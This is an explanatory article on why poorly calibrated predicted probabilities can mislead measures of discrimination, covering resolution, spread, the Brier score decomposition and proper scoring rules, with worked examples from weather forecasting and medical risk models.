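# Why poorly calibrated predicted probabilities can mislead measures of a model's discrimination and precision

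## Predicted risks, outcome rates and what each can tell us

A probabilistic prediction gives the chance that an event will happen instead of a plain yes or no. For example, a weather service might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%, and a medical risk model might put a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within ten years at 4%. Statisticians judge such predictions mainly on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the predicted chances match how often the event happens. Discrimination is how well the model separates cases with a high chance of the event from cases with a low one. A model can have either quality without the other, and there are many ways to score them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 measures for medical models alone.

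Some measures treated as measures of discrimination depend on how far apart the predicted risks are. This spread reliably indicates discrimination only when the predictions are well calibrated. Otherwise, a model can score well because its predictions are too extreme, or badly because they are too moderate, without any difference in how well it distinguishes cases from non-cases. Whittemore (2009) gives this warning about models of disease risk in *Evaluating Health Risk Models*.

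### Predicted risk and outcome rate

A single outcome cannot show whether a predicted probability was right or wrong, unless the prediction was exactly 0% or exactly 100%. In an example from workshop slides by ECMWF (2007), the European weather forecasting centre, the forecast was a 10% chance of rain and it rained. That day alone does not show whether the forecast was good. Assessing such forecasts requires many of them and a record of what followed each one.

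Whittemore's simple example is a population of women aged 50, where the event is breast cancer in the next ten years. Each woman has a true risk, which depends on everything that affects her chance of getting the disease and her chance of dying of something else first. Nobody knows all of those factors, so a model uses the measured ones to give each woman a number between 0 and 1, her *predicted risk*, r (Whittemore's term is "assigned risk"). All the women with the same predicted risk form a *risk group*. If a model gives nearly everyone a different number, analysts group predictions within the same narrow band. The share of a risk group in which the event happens is the group's *outcome rate*, π(r), and the share of the whole population in which it happens is the *base rate*, π.

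People in the same risk group usually have different true risks. Whittemore shows this with a hypothetical population in which four factors determine the true risk and a model uses only two of them. The model's top group has an outcome rate of 33%, but nobody in it has a true risk of 33%. About 64% of the group have a true risk of 26%, 32% have a true risk of 42%, and 4% have a true risk of 74%. The outcome rate is the average of these true risks, and it is the best estimate for each person in the group when only the two measured factors are known.

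### Calibration

A forecast is *calibrated* if the outcome rate π(r) equals the predicted risk r in every risk group. If a rain forecast is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

Van Calster and colleagues call this definition "moderate" calibration, the third of four increasingly strict levels. The strictest, strong calibration, requires the right probability for every combination of the model's inputs, which they regard as unachievable in practice. Whittemore's argument does not depend on it. The least strict, mean calibration, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the base rate. Many people check only this, which is a mistake because errors in opposite directions cancel. UCSF's *Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter for medical students and researchers, gives an example of a model whose average error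 is zero even though its predictions are 40 percentage points too high for a third of the population and 20 points too low for the rest.

Models often lose their calibration when applied to new populations. In Whittemore's invented population, each of the two factors that the model leaves out is present in 20% of people. If the same model is applied to a population in which each is present in 80%, people in the top group have the same measured factors as before, so their predicted risk is still 33%, but their outcome rate is 61.8%.

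This also happens with real patients, though less dramatically. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues applied it to 894 women from 2015 to 2019 and found 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of the predicted risks.

### Discrimination and spread

A forecaster who knows the base rate can be perfectly calibrated by giving it to everybody. In the UCSF chapter, a fictitious laboratory called AgnoSIA tells each of 300 cancer patients that the risk of recurrence within five years is 20%. The cancer returns in 61 of them, or 20.3%, so AgnoSIA's calibration is almost perfect, but its results are useless to a doctor deciding which of the 300 should have chemotherapy. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found a milder form of this weakness in samples of US National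 Weather Service rain forecasts, which were fairly well calibrated but somewhat weak at distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

AgnoSIA's forecast lacks *discrimination*, the ability to sort cases into groups with different outcome rates. Weather forecasters express this as a number, the *resolution*, which is the variance of the outcome rates across risk groups. With g(r) for the share of all cases that fall in the group with predicted risk r,

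resolution = Σ g(r) × [π(r) − π]²

Resolution is larger the further the groups' outcome rates are from the base rate. AgnoSIA has only one group, whose outcome rate is the base rate, so its resolution is zero.

The *spread* of a forecast has nearly the same formula, with the predicted risks in place of the outcome rates. With r̄ for the average predicted risk,

spread = Σ g(r) × [r − r̄]²

Forecasters usually speak of sharpness, the tendency to predict chances near 0 or 1 instead of near the average. They can calculate the spread of their predictions before they know whether it rained, because the formula doesn't use outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration, by contrast, as a joint property of the predictions and the events. Resolution also depends on the events.

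A forecaster can therefore change the spread at will by printing different numbers beside the same groups, without changing the resolution, so long as each group keeps a number of its own. If a forecaster swapped the labels, so that wet days carried a 10% forecast and dry days a 90% forecast, the forecasts would be badly wrong, but the days would still fall into two groups with very different amounts of rain. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a working group of weather researchers, notes in its definitions that a forecast can have resolution or sharpness even if it is wrong.

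A calibrated forecast has r equal to π(r) everywhere, so the two formulas give the same result and the spread is a good measure of discrimination. Neither is guaranteed for a miscalibrated forecast.

The usual medical definition of discrimination makes it easy to confuse predicted risks with outcome rates. Van Calster and colleagues define discrimination as the extent to which a model gives higher probabilities to people who have the event than to people who do not. This definition starts from the outcome and compares predictions, whereas Whittemore's starts from the risk group and compares outcomes. JWGFVR's guide calls the first "discrimination" and the second "resolution". The word "higher" is ambiguous because it could refer only to the ranking of predicted risks, or also to the size of the differences between them. Van Calster and colleagues hold that a measure of discrimination should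 use only the ranking. Whittemore's definition, which is based on outcome rates, also ignores the size of the differences between predicted risks, but several common measures take it into account.

### Two meanings of "precision"

Whittemore uses "precision" to mean discrimination, and warns that "using poorly calibrated assigned risks to measure a model's precision can be misleading." Other writers on disease risk use the word the same way. *Review of non-clinical risk models to aid prevention of breast cancer* has the heading "Discrimination (precision)" and covers positive predictive value under accuracy instead.

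In machine learning, precision is another name for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the event happens. A case is flagged if its predicted risk reaches a chosen cut-off. Among the 894 women, ADNEX with a cut-off of 10% flagged 578, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, so the positive predictive value was 72%.

Precision in Whittemore's sense describes a whole set of risk groups and involves no cut-off, whereas precision in the sense of positive predictive value depends on the cut-off and concerns only the people above it. To make a different point, Van Calster and colleagues divide every ADNEX probability by 100. This leaves the patients in the same order and the same groups, so discrimination in Whittemore's sense does not change. But no predicted risk can then exceed 1%, so nobody reaches the 10% cut-off and the positive predictive value cannot be calculated.

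Whittemore's sentence is about separating people into groups, though a reader from machine learning could take it to be about flagged cases. Poor calibration also causes problems with flagged cases, because it changes who gets flagged.

### The same groups under three forecasts

In an invented example, 80 of 400 people develop a disease within ten years, a base rate of 20%. A model sorts the 400 into four risk groups of 100, in which 5, 10, 20 and 45 people fall ill. Three forecasts use these groups and differ only in the risk they assign to each one. A second model sorts the same 400 people into four different groups of 100, in which 2, 8, 20 and 50 fall ill.

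| Risk group (100 people each) | First model: outcome rate | Calibrated forecast | Timid forecast | Bold forecast | Second model: outcome rate | Second model: predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 5% | 14% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 10% | 16% | 3% | 8% | 14% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| Highest | 45% | 45% | 30% | 65% | 50% | 36% |
| All 400 people | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

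The outcome rates here are long-run rates, without chance variation. In a real group of 100 people with a true average risk of 20%, the number who have the outcome would typically differ from 20 by about four through chance alone.

The timid forecast's predicted risks are too close to the base rate. They are 9 points too high in the lowest group, 6 points too high in the next, correct in the third and 15 points too low in the highest. The bold forecast's predicted risks are too far from the base rate. They are 4, 7 and 9 points too low in the three lower groups and 20 points too high in the highest. Van Calster and colleagues call predictions with too little spread "too modest" and predictions with too much "too confident".

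All three forecasts average 20%, the same as the base rate, so each forecast's errors add up to zero. An assessor who compared only the average with the base rate would find nothing wrong with any of them, but would see the errors by checking each group in the table.

Similarly, two of the fictitious laboratories in the UCSF chapter divide the 300 cancer patients into the same three groups of 100, in which the cancer returns in 33, 17 and 11 patients. One laboratory, Bleakhaus, reports risks of 50%, 35% and 20% for the three groups, while the other, PolyANA, reports 25%, 10% and 5%. The laboratories report different risks but are equally able to tell patients apart. A doctor who knew the true rates could correct either laboratory's figures without moving any patient to a different group.

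The bold and timid forecasts discriminate as well as the calibrated one, but they can lead patients to make worse decisions. In the highest group, where the rate is 45%, a person who is told the risk is 65% may agree to a treatment that the true figure would not justify, and a person who is told it is 30% may refuse one that the true figure would justify.

By Whittemore's argument, the calibrated, timid and bold forecasts in the table separate people equally well, because they put the same people into the same four groups. Some measures of discrimination still give the three very different scores, because those measures depend on the predicted percentages as well as the outcome rates.

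The second model separates people better than the first, with outcome rates that run from 2% to 50% instead of 5% to 45%. But its predicted risks run only from 10% to 36%, a narrower range than that of the first model's calibrated predictions. A researcher who compared the two models by the distance between their predicted risks would choose the model that separates people less well.

Whittemore posted the argument in June 2009, and a journal published it in 2010. It takes up a few sentences in a paper mostly about how much a risk model gains from adding another measurement, such as breast density or a genetic marker. The mathematics behind it comes from meteorology. In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by the mean squared difference between the predicted chance and what happened. In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split that score into parts, one of which depends on calibration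 and another on resolution.

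## How the Brier score separates calibration from discrimination

The Brier score is the average of (y − r)², where r is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 100% to every event and 0% to every non-event scores 0, and higher scores are worse. Forecasters can score badly by assigning the wrong risk to a group of cases, or by putting cases with very different chances of the event in the same group. Algebra splits the score exactly into a part for each fault, and the part that measures the grouping does not contain the predicted risks.

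### The score within one risk group

In the running example, the bold forecast assigns a 65% risk to each of the 100 people in the highest group, and 45 of them fall ill. Each of the 45 adds (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225 to the total squared error, and each of the other 55 adds 0.65² = 0.4225. The average for the group is 0.2875.

The same figure comes out in two pieces if the error is measured in two steps, from the outcome to the group's outcome rate and from there to the predicted risk:

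y − r = [y − π(r)] + [π(r) − r]

Squaring both sides gives

(y − r)² = [y − π(r)]² + [π(r) − r]² + 2 [y − π(r)] [π(r) − r]

The last piece, the cross term, averages to zero within every group. Everyone in a group has the same r and the same π(r), so π(r) − r is a constant, here −0.20. The other factor, y − π(r), is 0.55 for the 45 people who fall ill and −0.45 for the 55 who do not. These values sum to zero, since 45 × 0.55 and 55 × 0.45 both equal 24.75. The same happens in every group, whether or not r is a good prediction, because π(r) is the average of y in the group and deviations from an average add up to zero.

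The average of [y − π(r)]² is π(r)[1 − π(r)], the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate π(r). For the highest group, this variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The squared gap between predicted risk and outcome rate is 0.20² = 0.04, and the two add up to 0.2875, as before.

### The score across all groups

Averaging over the groups, with g(r) again standing for each group's share of all cases, gives

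Brier score = Σ g(r) [r − π(r)]² + Σ g(r) π(r) [1 − π(r)]

The second sum can be rewritten. The outcome rates average to the base rate, so it equals π − Σ g(r) π(r)². Resolution, the variance of the outcome rates, is Σ g(r) π(r)² − π². Substituting one into the other gives

Brier score = Σ g(r) [r − π(r)]² + π(1 − π) − resolution

The remaining sum is the calibration part, which is zero only if every group's predicted risk equals its outcome rate. Forecasters call π(1 − π) the uncertainty. It is the variance of the outcome, and also the Brier score from predicting the base rate for everyone. Resolution is how much good grouping lowers the score below that. Whittemore calls uncertainty minus resolution the *precision loss*.

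For the running example, where the base rate is 20% and the uncertainty is therefore 0.16, the parts are as follows.

| Forecast | Calibration part | Resolution | Precision loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16000 | 0.16000 |
| First model, calibrated | 0 | 0.02375 | 0.13625 | 0.13625 |
| First model, timid | 0.00855 | 0.02375 | 0.13625 | 0.14480 |
| First model, bold | 0.01365 | 0.02375 | 0.13625 | 0.14990 |
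| Second model | 0.00740 | 0.03420 | 0.12580 | 0.13320 |

The difference between the timid and bold forecasts' Brier scores, 0.145 and 0.150, comes entirely from calibration, so the timid forecaster's lower score doesn't mean it was better at telling people apart. The second model has the best score even though its predicted risks are wrong in three groups out of four, because the 0.01045 it gains in resolution over the first model outweighs the 0.0074 it loses through poor calibration.

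An analyst can also find the parts by subtraction. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* compares the Brier scores of three forecasts: the issued forecast, its recalibrated version, and the base rate for everyone. The calibration part is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, which for the bold forecast is 0.14990 − 0.13625 = 0.01365. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, 0.16 − 0.13625 = 0.02375. These are long-run figures. With a finite record of forecasts, the same calculation underestimates the Brier score that recalibration could reach, as *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out.

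### Predicted risks as labels

In the precision loss, r appears only inside π(r), where it identifies the group. Changing the numbers assigned to the same groups, or even replacing them with colors, therefore leaves the resolution unchanged. In *External Correspondence*, a review for psychologists, Yates (1982) notes that resolution could be calculated even if the forecast categories were not numbers. Yates was arguing against colleagues who had tried to infer resolution from the slope of a calibration curve.

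Yates gives an example with two market analysts who only ever put the chance of a price rise at 20% or 70%. When Analyst A says 20%, prices rise 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, they rise 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, prices always rise, and when B says 70%, they never do. Analyst A is perfectly calibrated, while Analyst B is badly calibrated but has perfect resolution. A smart investor would hire B and do the opposite of what the forecasts suggest. An investor who looked only at the Brier score would choose A, whose score must lie between 0.16 and 0.21, while B's lies between 0.49 and 0.64. A low Brier score is therefore not a measure of discrimination unless the calibration component is removed.

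A forecaster can also make the reverse mistake. Suppose a timid forecaster in the running example labeled the four groups 19.9%, 20%, 20.1% and 20.2%. Resolution would still be 0.02375, because the groups are still distinct, but the Brier score would be 0.1597, hardly better than the 0.16 of someone who knows only the base rate. Poor calibration would cancel nearly all the benefit of sorting people well. This is one reason Yates complained that psychologists wrongly described calibration and resolution as independent. Both are calculated from the outcome rates, so a forecaster who sorts cases more finely without changing the numbers much gains resolution but loses calibration.

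Relabelling is harmless only if it is one-to-one. If two groups end up with the same label they become one group, and resolution falls by

[g₁ g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)] × (π₁ − π₂)²

where g₁ and g₂ are the two groups' shares of all cases and π₁ and π₂ are their outcome rates. Rounding can do this by accident. Rounded to the nearest ten points, the timid forecast's 14%, 16%, 20% and 30% become 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%, which merges the second group with the third. Their outcome rates are 10% and 20%, so resolution falls by 0.125 × 0.01 = 0.00125, to 0.0225. Merging the two highest groups, with rates of 20% and 45%, would cost six times as much. Merging groups that have the same outcome rate costs nothing.

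Splitting a group has the opposite effect, which is how an extra measurement improves a model. In the version of Whittemore's invented population where the unmeasured factors are common, measuring one more factor splits the model's highest-risk group, whose outcome rate is 61.8%, into one group with a rate of 38.8% and another with a rate of 67.6%. Across the whole population, resolution rises only from 0.0257 to 0.0270. The highest-risk group makes up 8% of the population but accounts for more than four-fifths of that gain. Whittemore concludes that if the factor were difficult to measure, it might be worth measuring only in people whom the simpler model puts at highest risk.

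### The risk-outcome correlation

Resolution is in awkward units, since it is a variance of proportions. Whittemore also expresses it as a correlation between each person's outcome y and the outcome rate π(r) of that person's group. Within a group, the average of y × π(r) is π(r)², so the covariance of y with π(r) over the whole population is Σ g(r) π(r)² − π², which is the resolution again. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the *risk-outcome correlation*, ρ:

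ρ = √[resolution / π(1 − π)]

The square of ρ is the share of the uncertainty that the grouping removes, and the precision loss is (1 − ρ²) × π(1 − π). In the running example, ρ is 0.385 for the first model and 0.462 for the second, so their groups remove 15% and 21% of the uncertainty, respectively.

The definition uses the outcome rate π(r), which is easy to confuse with the predicted risk r. For the bold forecast, using r gives a correlation with outcomes of 0.376 instead of 0.385, although the groups are the same. For the timid forecast, the correlation is the same either way, because each prediction is exactly two-fifths as far from 20% as the corresponding outcome rate, and scaling every distance by the same factor does not change a correlation.

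### The ceiling set by true risks

No model can have a resolution greater than the variance of people's true risks. Since a group's outcome rate is the average of its members' true risks, p, the total variance of the true risks, σ², is the variance between groups plus the average variance within them:

σ² = resolution + average variance of true risk within groups

A variance cannot be negative, so resolution is at most σ². It reaches σ² only if everyone in each group has the same true risk.

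There is a second limit above that one. A true risk lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p, and the average of p² is at most π. Since σ² is the average of p² minus π², it is at most π − π², or π(1 − π). It gets that high only when every true risk is 0 or 1, that is, when full knowledge would settle each person's outcome in advance. Altogether,

0 ≤ resolution ≤ σ² ≤ π(1 − π)

Whittemore's two invented populations show how much the ceiling on resolution matters. The base rate is 10% in both, so π(1 − π) is 0.09. The variance of true risks, σ², is 0.0030 in population A, where the unmeasured factors are rare, and 0.0283 in population B, where they are common. The same two-factor model has a resolution of 0.0024 in A and 0.0257 in B. Its risk-outcome correlation is also much higher in B (0.534) than in A (0.163), mostly because the populations differ. A perfect model, which gave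 everyone their true risk, would reach only 0.181 in A and 0.561 in B, so the two-factor model is fairly close to the best possible in both. A researcher who tested the two-factor model in B and a three-factor model in A would find correlations of 0.534 and 0.172 and would prefer the two-factor model, even though the three-factor model is better in each population.

The ceiling can be very low for a rare disease. Whittemore took two published models of a common type of breast cancer, developed from the Nurses' Health Study, and calculated the ten-year risks they imply for women aged 50. The base rate is 2.02%, so the standard deviation of true risk cannot exceed 14.1 percentage points. The standard deviation of the outcome rates is 1.04 points for the model based on age, family history and similar facts, and 1.22 points for the model that adds an estimate of the hormone estradiol in the blood.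 The formula gives risk-outcome correlations of about 0.07 and 0.09. (Whittemore prints 3.1% and 4.6%, which do not follow from the standard deviations in the same passage.) Adding the hormone estimate lowers the precision loss by only 0.00004.

The uncertainty π(1 − π) also makes raw Brier scores from different populations hard to compare. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who have seen different patients and scored 0.13 and 0.23. Lower scores are better, but if 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, giving all of them a 10% risk would have scored 0.09, so the first diagnostician did 0.04 worse than the base rate. If 45% of the second's patients had it, giving all of them a 45% risk would have scored 0.2475, so the second did 0.0175 better than the base rate.

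Forecasters can do worse than someone who always predicts the base rate. Yates asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to state the chances of each team in 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 13 of the games, so someone who gave the home team a 65% chance every time would have had a Brier score of 0.2275. Only nine of the 38 did better than that, and 15 did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% for every game. The comparison with the base rate is a little unfair, since nobody knew beforehand that home teams would win 65% of the games.

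### How the decomposition developed

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders split Brier's score into a calibration part and the average of π(r)[1 − π(r)] in a 1958 report for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and published the result in 1963. This average is Whittemore's precision loss, but Sanders called it the "resolution", which is confusing because lower values are better. Murphy's 1973 version divided this average into the uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot change, and the variance of the outcome rates, which the forecaster's grouping determines. Meteorologists now use "resolution" for that variance.

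Yates reports that Sanders, after years of work on weather forecasts, concluded that calibration errors make up a much smaller share of the Brier score than the other part does, and that removing them entirely would not improve forecasting skill much. The small share is weak evidence for this, because the other part includes the uncertainty. In the running example, the bold forecast's calibration part is only 9% of its Brier score, yet it cancels more than half of the improvement from the model's resolution. Sanders's stronger evidence is that as weather forecasts got worse between one day ahead and four days ahead, most of the decline was in resolution, while calibration held up.

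Yates proposed a different split, which needs no risk groups at all:

Brier score = π(1 − π) + spread + (r̄ − π)² − 2 × covariance of r and y

Here r̄ is the average predicted risk. For the bold forecast the sum is 0.16 + 0.0689 + 0 − 0.0790 = 0.1499. The formula is convenient when every case has a different predicted risk. Yates wrote that the covariance "indexes the heart of forecasting skill", but it depends on the predicted risks the forecaster assigns to the groups. It is 0.0095 for the timid forecast, 0.02375 for the calibrated one and 0.0395 for the bold one, although the groups are identical and all three forecasts therefore have the same resolution.

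As Yates noticed, the formula also appears to reward a forecaster for keeping the spread of predictions small, although predictions with no spread have no covariance with the outcomes either. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Vieira, 2026) regroups the terms into three that can never be negative. The first is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes, the second is zero when predictions and outcomes are perfectly correlated, and the third is (r̄ − π)². All three are zero for a perfect forecast, so its predictions must vary exactly as much as the outcomes do.

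### Other proper scoring rules

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. This is because the score for a single group, π(r)[1 − π(r)] + [π(r) − r]², is smallest when r equals π(r). The average absolute error is not proper. If 45% of a group fall ill, predicting 45% gives an average absolute error of 0.495, while predicting 0% gives 0.45, so forecasters would score better by saying that nobody in the group is at risk.

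DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove that every proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a *refinement* part that depends only on the groups and their outcome rates. They also show that replacing each of a forecaster's predictions with its group's outcome rate makes the calibration part as good as possible and leaves the refinement part unchanged.

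Good calibration is therefore easy to achieve, in theory. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if it doesn't matter how much information they contain. In *Calibeating* (2022), Foster and Hart argue that calibration errors can always be made arbitrarily small, so calibration alone cannot identify an expert, whereas the sorting of cases into groups does show expertise. They therefore recommend judging forecasters by the whole Brier score, and they give a procedure that improves any forecaster's calibration as the forecasts come in, without making the sorting worse.

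The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the running example, the uncertainty under this rule is 0.500. The first model's groups reduce it by 0.072 for all three forecasts, so miscalibration doesn't change the discrimination part, just as under the Brier score. The calibration part is 0 for the calibrated forecast, 0.027 for the timid one and 0.053 for the bold one. The bold forecast's calibration error is about twice the timid one's, compared with 1.6 times under the Brier score.

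The size of the discrimination part also depends on the scoring rule, and two rules can rank the same pair of models differently. DeGroot and Fienberg describe when every strictly proper rule ranks the same model higher. This happens when that model is *more refined*, meaning that randomly mixing its groups could turn its outcome rates into the other's. For models with equal-sized groups, we can check this by listing each model's outcome rates from lowest to highest and comparing the running totals. The second model's totals are 2, 10, 30 and 80, and the first model's are 5, 15, 35 and 80. The second model's totals are never higher and the final totals are equal, so it discriminates better under every strictly proper rule. If the totals crossed, the ranking would depend on the rule.

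*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends the split from yes-or-no events to forecasts of averages, quantiles and whole probability distributions, as long as the scoring rule suits the quantity being forecast. In one of its examples, the outcome is the sum of two independent random numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a forecaster can learn the first in advance. A forecaster who knows neither number and always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 2. One who learns the first number and reports it has an error of 1. Another learns the first number but reports it with the sign reversed, and has an error of 5. The last two forecasters have the same resolution, 1, so the difference of 4 between their errors is entirely due to calibration. Pohle also proves that a forecast containing all the information in another can never have lower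 resolution than the other.

Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, rewrite the two parts in terms of outcome rates instead of individual outcomes. Their result covers all the scoring rules suited to forecasts of an average, including squared error. The discrimination part is the average loss from using the base rate π to predict the outcome rate π(r), and the miscalibration part is the average loss from using the prediction r to predict π(r). With squared error, these are the averages of [π(r) − π]² and [π(r) − r]². The value of r enters only the miscalibration part, so under any of these rules, a forecaster who keeps the same groups but gives them more or less extreme predictions changes the miscalibration part and leaves the discrimination part the same.

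## When the spread of predictions can stand in for discrimination

Measuring the resolution of a model that predicts ten-year cancer risk takes ten years, because resolution depends on the outcomes. The spread of the predictions can be computed as soon as the model makes them, so forecasters and doctors have often proposed using it to judge how well a model tells cases apart, nearly always on the condition that the model is calibrated. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so using spread this way requires knowing how close to calibrated the model must be.

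### How calibration errors change the spread

Let d(r) = r − π(r) be the calibration error of a risk group. Each predicted risk is then the group's outcome rate plus its error, and the variance of a sum gives

spread = resolution + variance of d + 2 × covariance of π(r) and d

When a forecast is calibrated, d is zero in every group, so spread equals resolution. In a miscalibrated forecast, the covariance can be positive or negative, so spread can be larger or smaller than resolution. The running example includes both cases.

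| Forecast | Resolution | Variance of errors | 2 × covariance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | 0.0238 | 0 | 0 | 0.0238 |
| First model, timid | 0.0238 | 0.0086 | −0.0285 | 0.0038 |
| First model, bold | 0.0238 | 0.0137 | +0.0315 | 0.0689 |
| Second model | 0.0342 | 0.0074 | −0.0318 | 0.0098 |

The bold forecast's errors rise with the outcome rates, so its spread is 2.9 times its resolution. The timid forecast's errors fall as the outcome rates rise, and its spread is 16% of its resolution. The second model has the highest resolution in the table, but its spread is less than half that of the first model's calibrated forecast.

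A forecast can have equal spread and resolution without being calibrated. If every predicted risk is 5 percentage points too high, spread still equals resolution because the errors don't vary. Spread and resolution also both stay at 0.0238 if the first model's calibrated predictions are assigned to the groups in reverse order, with 45% for the lowest-risk group, then 20%, 10% and 5%. The people with the highest predicted risk are then the least likely to fall ill.

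Spread can also be large when there is no discrimination. Suppose a forecaster picks 80 of the 400 people at random, gives them a risk of 100%, and gives everyone else 0%. The average prediction is 20%, which matches the base rate. The spread is 0.16, the largest possible with that average, and the resolution is zero because 20% of each group falls ill.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Weather forecasters and statisticians often predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed, by giving a probability distribution, and they call the forecast sharp if the distribution is narrow. For a yes-or-no event, if two sets of forecasts have the same average predicted risk, the set whose risks are more spread out across cases is sharper. This is because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risk r is r(1 − r), and its average over all cases is r̄(1 − r̄) minus the variance of the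 predicted risks, where r̄ is the average predicted risk.

Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest forecasts "subject to calibration", in response to a habit of checking only calibration. In their simulation, four forecasters passed the usual calibration check, but only one made full use of the available information. That forecaster's 90% prediction intervals averaged 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution.

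They also applied the rule to 5,136 two-hour forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. One method, which used readings from nearby weather towers and allowed for changes in the weather regime, had 90% intervals averaging 5.31 metres per second, compared with 6.55 for a standard time-series method. The narrower intervals contained the actual wind speed 88.4% of the time, so they were slightly too narrow. If the errors were bell-shaped, widening the intervals by about 5% would fix this, which is much less than the 19% difference between the methods. The narrower method also had the better average score on a proper scoring rule, which reflects both calibration and sharpness. The comparison would be much less convincing without the coverage figures and the score.

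Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, but they deliberately left open how strong the calibration had to be. Weak forms of calibration are not enough for the equivalence to hold. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) gives an example in which the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no forecaster has any further information. The ideal forecast is always the whole range. A forecaster could instead pick the lower or upper half at random each time. These forecasts average out to the correct overall distribution and have only a quarter of the ideal forecast's variance, but the outcome falls outside the chosen half of the range half the time. For risk models, the equivalent mistake is to check only that the average predicted risk matches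 the base rate.

According to Pohle, Tsyplakov proved the conjecture in 2011 for forecasts that are correct on average among cases that receive the same forecast. For yes-or-no events, this is the usual requirement that r equal π(r) in every group. Tsyplakov doubted that the principle had much practical use because perfect calibration is hard to achieve.

Pohle agrees that miscalibration is the rule, and proposes replacing sharpness with resolution, which is also meaningful for miscalibrated forecasts. In Pohle's earlier example, the outcome is the sum of two random numbers and a forecaster learns the first in advance. Suppose instead that the forecaster sees the first number only with added noise of variance s, and reports that noisy value as the forecast. The spread of the forecasts is then 1 + s, and their resolution is 1/(1 + s). When s rises from 0.5 to 1, the spread rises from 1.5 to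 2 and the resolution falls from 0.67 to 0.5. Noisier information makes the forecasts more spread out and less informative, so a ranking by spread would put the worst-informed forecaster first.

The noisy forecast is still useful when s is below 1, because its mean squared error is 1 + s, compared with 2 for always predicting the average. A rule that allows only calibrated forecasts would exclude the noisy forecast and keep the useless one that always predicts the average.

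Pohle concedes that sharpness is much easier to measure than resolution, because resolution requires estimating how outcomes are distributed after each forecast. That is hard when every forecast is a whole distribution, but easier for yes-or-no events, where an analyst needs only the outcome rate in each risk group.

### Judging medical models by their risk distribution

Stern (2009), in *The Risk Distribution Curve and Its Derivatives*, argues for using the spread of predicted risks in medicine. He compares the estimated distribution of ten-year cardiovascular risk among US adults, which averages 6.8%, with a narrower and a wider distribution that have the same average. In the narrower one, nobody's risk is above 20%. In the wider one, 5.6% of people are above 20% and 58% are below 5%, which helps doctors more in deciding whom to treat. The AUC, the chance that a random person who has the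 event was given a higher risk than a random person who does not, rises from 0.53 for the narrower distribution to 0.77 for the wider one.

Stern's calculation assumes calibration when it divides each risk group into events and non-events. If 100 people have a predicted risk of 25%, Stern counts 25 events and 75 non-events. If the true rate were 15%, the curves for patients with and without events would both be wrong, and so would the AUC. Stern says that discrimination should be judged once calibration has been established, and quotes the biostatistician Frank Harrell's view that a better model goes further "out on a limb while still maintaining calibration."

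Stern (2023) goes further and gives formulas for calculating the usual measures from the average risk and the standard deviation (SD) of the predicted risks. Two of them are

AUC ≈ 0.5 + 0.28 × SD / [π(1 − π)]

Brier score = π(1 − π) − SD²

The AUC formula is an approximation that works best for AUCs up to about 0.75. The Brier formula is exact for calibrated models. For the calibrated forecast in the running example, the AUC formula gives 0.77, close to the actual 0.75. For the timid and bold forecasts it gives 0.61 and 0.96, although their actual AUCs are also 0.75. The Brier formula gives 0.091 for the bold forecast, which would be the best score in the example. The bold forecast's actual score is 0.150, the worst of the three for the first model.

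Stern also tested the idea on patients, with Smith and Gurm, in *Improving the Presentation and Understanding of Risk Models* (2015). They built five models of the risk of dying in hospital for 60,654 people who had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. The simplest used only age and sex, and each of the others added more predictors. As predictors were added, the distribution of predicted risks widened and the AUC rose from 0.662 to 0.921. The calibration plots lay close to the ideal line, so the calibration condition seems to hold, though calibration is easier to achieve on the patients used to build a model than on new ones. The number of deaths among the patients ranked at highest risk is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the size of the predictions. Of the 668 deaths, 183 were in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk under the simplest model, and 510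 under the fullest.

Their advice on comparing models is less careful. They write that a difference in the location of two risk distributions shows a difference in calibration, and that a difference in dispersion shows a difference in discrimination. The timid and bold forecasts are a counterexample. They have the same location, with an average of 20%, and very different dispersion, but they discriminate equally well and differ only in calibration.

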